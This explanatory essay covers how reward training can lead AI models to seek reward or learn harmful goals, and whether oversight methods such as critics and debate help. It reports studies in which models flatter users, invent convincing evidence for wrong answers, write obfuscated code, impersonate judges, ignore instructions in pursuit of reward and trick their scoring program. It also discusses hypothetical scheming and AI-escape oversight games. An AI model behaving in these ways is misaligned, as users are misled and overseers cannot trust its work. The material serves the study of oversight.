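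R = pa + (1 − p)b

Here *p* is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward and acts on it, *a* is its average reward in those attempts, and *b* is its average reward in the others. The post calls *a* the reward-seeking skill and *b* the local skill. Suppose that at first *p* = 0.01, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4. Reasoning about reward doubles the model's average reward, but the model does it in only 1% of attempts, so the expected reward is 0.008 + 0.396 = 0.404.

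Training can raise R by making the model reason about reward more often or by improving either skill. The post writes *p*, *a* and *b* as S-shaped functions of hidden quantities, their log-odds, which can rise or fall without limit. If training follows the slope of R, the log-odds change at these rates:

- reasoning about reward: p(1 − p)(a − b)
- reward-seeking skill: pa(1 − a)
- local skill: (1 − p)b(1 − b)

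The post also multiplies the rates for the two skills by "learnabilities", which let one skill improve more easily than the other. The model practises a skill only in attempts that use it, so the more common way of working also improves faster.

With the starting numbers above and equal learnabilities, the rate is about 0.004 for reasoning about reward and 0.24 for the local skill, so the local skill improves 60 times as fast. If *a* stays at 0.8, *b* catches up while *p* is still about 1%. Reasoning about reward then has no advantage left, and it stays rare.

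Now suppose the model trains on 100 different tasks with the same starting numbers. Asking what the grader will check can help with both a tax return and a computer program, so practice on one task makes the model more likely to do so on all of them. But knowing about worn compressors helps only with refrigeration. If reasoning about reward carries over completely and local skills don't carry over at all, the rate for reasoning about reward rises a hundredfold to about 0.4, while the rate for each local skill stays at 0.24.

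In this simplified version, if there are more than about 73 tasks, the model will reason about reward in most attempts before its local skills catch up. If *p* starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the threshold rises to about 710 tasks. The post likewise finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied training must be for it to take over, and that the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Once reward-seeking has taken over, the model hardly practises its local skills. Since the model could have reached a perfect score through either reward-seeking or local skills, the final score doesn't reveal which it used.

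Reward-seeking can also win if the two skills start out equal but the reward-seeking skill improves much faster. The post then simulates up to 10,000 tasks with different starting points, where what the model learns on one task carries over more to similar tasks. More variety still leads to more reward-seeking, as long as reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as the local skills.

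The author calls several of the model's assumptions strong and unrealistic. The model classes every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, represents reward-seeking as a single quantity, and adds up what the AI learns from different tasks. The author also assumes that what the AI learns when it isn't thinking about reward doesn't help it when it is. But an AI that learns more about refrigeration could also use that knowledge to impress a manager. The author expects that allowing for this would make reward-seeking more likely.

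Other changes would make it less likely. The model leaves out the effort of reasoning about reward, as one commenter objected, and saving that effort is the main advantage of Carlsmith's employee who never thinks about the supervisor. "Local" skills may also carry over widely. Arithmetic helps with many tasks, and a concern for profit could help with every business decision. If all the training tasks are about business, making them more varied might strengthen that concern as much as it strengthens reward-seeking. And if the manager is hard to fool, *a* may never be much higher than *b*.

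The post proposes testing the model on language models that researchers have trained to do better on some tasks when they reason about reward. Researchers could measure how much learning carries over between tasks, and check whether training on more tasks lets reward-seeking win out when it starts out rarer. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking tended to increase over one of OpenAI's training runs, which fits the model but doesn't show that the variety of tasks caused the increase.

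### When forecasts can't tell two goals apart

Even if a model learns a long-run goal, it may learn the wrong one. Carlsmith thinks an overseer's judgement of future consequences will usually be "noisier" than a reward based on the consequences themselves. A manager who overlooks harm to people outside the firm may not be able to distinguish a model whose goal is profit within decent limits from one whose goal is profit regardless of harm.

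Suppose the model makes 200 decisions in training. In 190 of them, the most profitable plan harms nobody. In the other 10, it does serious harm, and the developer would prefer a harmless plan that is slightly less profitable. In those 10 cases, the manager gives the top score to the harmless plan if they notice the harm, and to the harmful plan if they don't. The table shows how many top scores two models would get.

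| Harms the manager notices | Model that ignores harm | Model that avoids harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 200 | 190 |
| 3 of 10 | 197 | 193 |
| 5 of 10 | 195 | 195 |
| 8 of 10 | 192 | 198 |
| 10 of 10 | 190 | 200 |

The scores favour neither goal if the manager notices half the harms, but training favours the model that ignores harm if the manager notices fewer. A reward-seeker that could predict which harms the manager would notice would get 200 top scores in every row. If training contains no harmful plans, both models get 200 and the developer can't tell them apart by their scores.

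Carlsmith is more concerned that the wrong long-run goal could turn a model into a schemer. A model that wants three-year profit by any means may realise that the developer would correct this, and behave well until correction becomes difficult. The training also gives it practice in planning over the whole period that the manager's judgements cover. Carlsmith points out that a developer who relies on honesty to keep such a model in check may not be able to tell whether it has learned to be honest either.

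The risk may be smaller for several reasons. Some harms appear before the manager scores the plan. If a plan pollutes a river, for example, complaints may come within weeks. Pretraining may also have given the model some concern for other people, so later training doesn't have to create that concern from a handful of cases. And where pursuing the intended goal already earns nearly full reward, a model gains little by pursuing reward instead.

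The model might also learn a false belief instead of a bad goal. After the manager rewards several harmful plans, the model might conclude that the developer doesn't mind the harm. Mallen describes a similar case in which training convinces a helpful assistant that users want whatever earns reward. Such a model might behave better if someone corrected its belief, but a model that didn't care about harm would have no reason to change.

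Waiting three years for the accounts wouldn't necessarily help, because they would show the profit but not the harm, unless the firm had to pay for it. Otherwise, the developer would have to measure the harm separately. Carlsmith's comparison favours real outcomes only if the reward includes the harm that people can see by then.

I think coarse feedback is much more likely to produce a model that ignores harm than a schemer. To produce a model that ignores harm, the manager only has to keep missing the same kinds of harm, which managers already do. A schemer would also have to expect the developer to correct its goal, and care enough about distant profit to hide that goal in the meantime.

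## What models have done under weaker and stronger oversight

Researchers can compare a model's reward with a separate measure of what the developer wanted, because high reward alone doesn't show what goal the model has learned. If both rise during training, the reward has made the model better at producing the intended outcome, whatever the model's goal is. If the reward rises while the outcome stalls or gets worse, the model has learned to increase its reward in ways that don't improve the outcome. Most experiments of this kind use short tasks with known answers, because otherwise researchers couldn't measure the outcome.

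### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

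A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points less than an honest one on the primary signal and 3 points more on user ratings. If the ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, flattery changes the total by

3*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 5*w* − 2

Training discourages flattery when *w* is below 0.4 and encourages it when *w* is higher. A developer who raises *w* from 0.35 to 0.45 therefore starts training the model to flatter, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

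Before the release, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests found little wrong. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measure much the same immediate approval that the reward had encouraged.

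OpenAI wrote in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer even when it comes from real users, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The behavior also doesn't show that the model cared about ratings, since a simple habit of agreeing with people would have earned the same thumbs-up. OpenAI could correct the mistake quickly because the flattery was obvious within days, whereas the flaws in a bad business plan might take years to appear.

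### Selling to customers who can't check

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. For the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for a real product. Twenty customers with different personalities, simulated by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the pitches and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more pitches like the one most customers chose. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with election statements and social media posts about news stories.

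The models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked their messages for false claims against the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. The table shows the results for text feedback. The second column shows how far the trained model's win rate against the original model exceeded 50%.

| Task and model | Extra wins (points) | False messages before | False messages after |
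|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing, although the article said at least 78.

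The effect varies more than the paper's headline figures suggest. The abstract pairs a 6.3% sales gain with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. Llama's social media posts became more accurate under both methods. With the simpler method, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products 57% more often but won almost no extra customers.

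The gains carried over to real people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of pitches from the original and trained Llama models, and the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases.

The simulated customers saw only the pitches and never received the watch case, so a false claim couldn't lead to returns or lost customers. The experiment supports the worry that rewarding immediate appeal can make a model less honest, but it doesn't show whether the dishonesty would have reduced the seller's profit later. The shopping chatbot described earlier, which was trained on immediate feedback, is better evidence on that point because its simulated customers found out what they had bought.

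### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly compared human approval with the truth. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program.

The researchers knew the right answers but rewarded the models based on something closer to human judgement. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

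Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
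| Questions, chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they weren't being lazy.

The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote more tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they had to rely on their own tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

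The programming task resembles the profit problem because models were graded on two easy tests instead of the full set, which averaged 34 tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So training could have taught the models to do the work properly, but the poor reward prevented it. This supports Carlsmith's claim that the quality of grading matters a great deal, at least for models too simple to make elaborate plans about their overseers.

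The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the new model. A tool that catches deliberate deception may therefore miss errors that a model has learned to make convincing.

### How far to push a reward model

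These studies mostly compare a model before and after training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how scores change as optimisation increases. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or with "best-of-*n*", which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With more optimisation, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

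To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's choices of answer have moved from those of the original model. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely follow

best-of-*n*: R = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more answers than that lowers the gold score. If a better proxy halves β, the peak is twice as high and occurs at twice the value of *d*.

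Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more comparisons generally improved the gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from the original worked no better than stopping early. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same point, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects stronger models to exploit the same overseer more. But the models were from the GPT-3 era, and a model that understands its overseer could behave very differently.

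As in the earlier example of a manager choosing among a million plans, normally distributed errors unrelated to true quality wouldn't make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that some of the proxies' errors must be of another kind. The proxies probably gave top scores to some bad answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning still fitted the results well. Models often gain undeserved approval by giving longer answers, but correcting for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

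Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of feedback can support. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If people have made M comparisons, and a fraction *p* of all possible answers is relevant to any one question, then the average gain in true reward is at most

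σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)})

where K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. The expression combines two limits. A model that hardly moves from where it started can't improve much, which gives the limit with K. The other comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, and on average no more than 2*p*M of those are relevant to the question. The best of these can exceed the average by only so much, for the same reason that the manager's largest overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans.

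If *p* is 0.01 and people have made 100,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to about 3.9σ. With a million comparisons, the limit is about 4.5σ, only 14% higher. The formula also suggests stopping optimisation at a KL divergence of about 7.6 with 100,000 comparisons, because going further can't raise the limit and may let the model exploit the proxy's mistakes. In experiments with a much larger gold model than Gao's, the predicted relationship explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

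But this theory rules out shared blind spots, because the people in it are always more likely to prefer the better answer, even if their comparisons are noisy. If a manager overlooks the same harm every time, the reward model will not learn to penalize it, even from a million comparisons. So for the profit example, the formula is closer to a best case than to a forecast.

The gold model may also be easy to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared ordinary AI judges with judges that reason before giving a score. Unlike models trained against ordinary judges, those trained against reasoning judges scored well with a separate gold-standard judge, but they did so by learning to write "adversarial outputs" that exploited weaknesses in the judges. These outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with an AI judge. A rising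 gold score can therefore mean that the model has learned to fool the gold judge as well as the judge it was trained against.

### Training with a critic

Another way to strengthen oversight is to help the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In the basic version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the model argued that the solution was wrong, and the judge then voted eight times. If six votes accepted the solution, for example, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to check the results.

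Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began adding fake comments from the judge or the critic to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them, and by 60%, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The critic largely prevented this. The table gives each method's best accuracy on new problems.

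| Training method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and training on the right answers. Perhaps more usefully, accuracy stayed close to its peak as training continued. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that depends on stopping at the right moment isn't much use to them.

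This is some of the best evidence that better oversight can change what a model learns, because the researchers trained the model and then measured its real accuracy. But in early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, and they think that without such restrictions a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply helped, though the solver then used capital letters and accusations too.

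The cheating developed faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side than when it saw only one. Many companies collect human preferences through such side-by-side comparisons. In a similar experiment by Wells and others, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with false objections. Kenton and colleagues think the difference in results may come from the task. Wells's model could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave it something to learn.

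A judge of business plans would probably find this harder. In maths, a critic can point to a step that doesn't follow, and the judge can check it. If a critic of a business plan objects that customers will leave in two years, the judge has to make another forecast to decide whether that's right. Kenton and colleagues likewise warn that judges may have more trouble telling sound reasoning from persuasion when a question has no clear answer.

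### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate improves a judge's decisions. They trained no models, but tested five pairs, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and logic puzzles. A critic clearly improved the judge's decisions in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two.

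In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. If it holds, a manager would gain little from an AI reviewer that understands the business no better than the manager does, or from a more knowledgeable one whose objections the manager never checks.

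Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers, which judges in the successful pairs accepted 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the behaviour that produced it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further replies made no measurable difference. Kenton's experiment suggests replies can matter more once the critic has been learning to win.

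Debate may help people more reliably than it helps weak AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

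The adviser condition is similar to ordinary human feedback, where a person hears only the model's case for its own answer. The improvement from debate is encouraging for a manager who starts with the wrong idea about a market. But each question had only two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time, and participants were still wrong in more than 40% of cases after a debate. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy to 65.3%.

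Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When one judge in a group of similar AI judges disagreed with the rest, it switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. A developer who replaces one AI overseer with a committee of near-identical copies may therefore gain very little.

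### When the model is much stronger than its overseer

All these results depend on the size of the gap between the overseer and the model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with four games in which one model tries to get past another. They rated the models with Elo scores, the chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games out of 11.

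The researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model whose general ability was 400 points above the overseer's. The overseer could work through a chain in which it checks a slightly stronger model, that model checks a stronger one, and so on.

| Game | Overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player with a secret role | 13.5% |
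| Backdoor code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further for stronger models. A chain of overseers doesn't always help, because every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against an equally able opponent, perhaps because the rules favour the overseer. Against a model that is 400 points more able, the overseer wins 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them in ability, the overseer at each step has a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. With two evenly spaced models in between, all three steps succeed 56% of the time. If the rules didn't favour the overseer, it would win 9% of the time directly and 6% with one model in between.

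The games also differ in which side gains more from being smarter. In debate, being stronger helped judges but not debaters, which is what a developer would hope for. In the code game, attackers improved faster than the models checking them. But smarter attackers mainly got better at writing hidden behaviour that worked, and their working programs were no harder to catch.

Engels and colleagues told the models to act as attackers or overseers, so these figures are better evidence about detection than about training. They don't show what a model would learn from an overseer that catches half its tricks. As with the auditor and the persuasive reports, whether catching half is enough depends on how much reward the model can get honestly.

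### Signs that models aim at the grade

Kenton's experiment also tested what happens when a model's instructions conflict with its reward. The researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, and its solutions sometimes revealed the instruction. With more training, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems about as well as a solver with normal instructions, because right answers earned more reward.

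The critic showed the same pattern, with a worse result. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but it earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution, so it learned to quibble and hardly ever conceded. Telling a model during training to work for the firm's long-run profit may therefore have little effect if the reward consistently favours something else.

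Neither result shows that the models wanted reward, since both behaviours could be habits. The solver's impersonation of the judge is a clearer sign of wanting reward, because posing as a judge makes sense only as a way to influence one. But the impersonation could still have become a habit after a few early attempts succeeded.

A model's written reasoning can be more direct evidence. In their 2025 anti-scheming study, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research reported reasoning about reward that had emerged without anyone trying to produce it. Højmark and colleagues later found that reward-seeking tended to increase during one of OpenAI's training runs, which suggests that such reasoning wasn't limited to a few odd transcripts. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had worked together for days on tricking the program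 that scored them (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how that program worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

What models learn about pleasing a grader can also carry over to new graders and tasks. Wen's programming model trained on a fixed pair of simple tests, yet its wrong programs passed tests that evaluators made up later. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar in maths. When a judge gave the reward, the model earned almost as much on new problems as on its training problems, but the gap was much larger when the reward depended on the right answers. This is what one would expect if ways of convincing a judge carry over to new problems better than mathematical skills do. But the gap was small with a critic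 too, and the researchers don't know why.

The effects may reach beyond the graded tasks. El and Zou describe earlier work by Betley and others, in which models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and others observed that reward hacking can lead to the same kind of wider misalignment. If that also happens when models are trained on business tasks, a manager who keeps rewarding misleading sales reports may end up with a model that also misleads people about its safety checks, even if nobody rewarded it for that.
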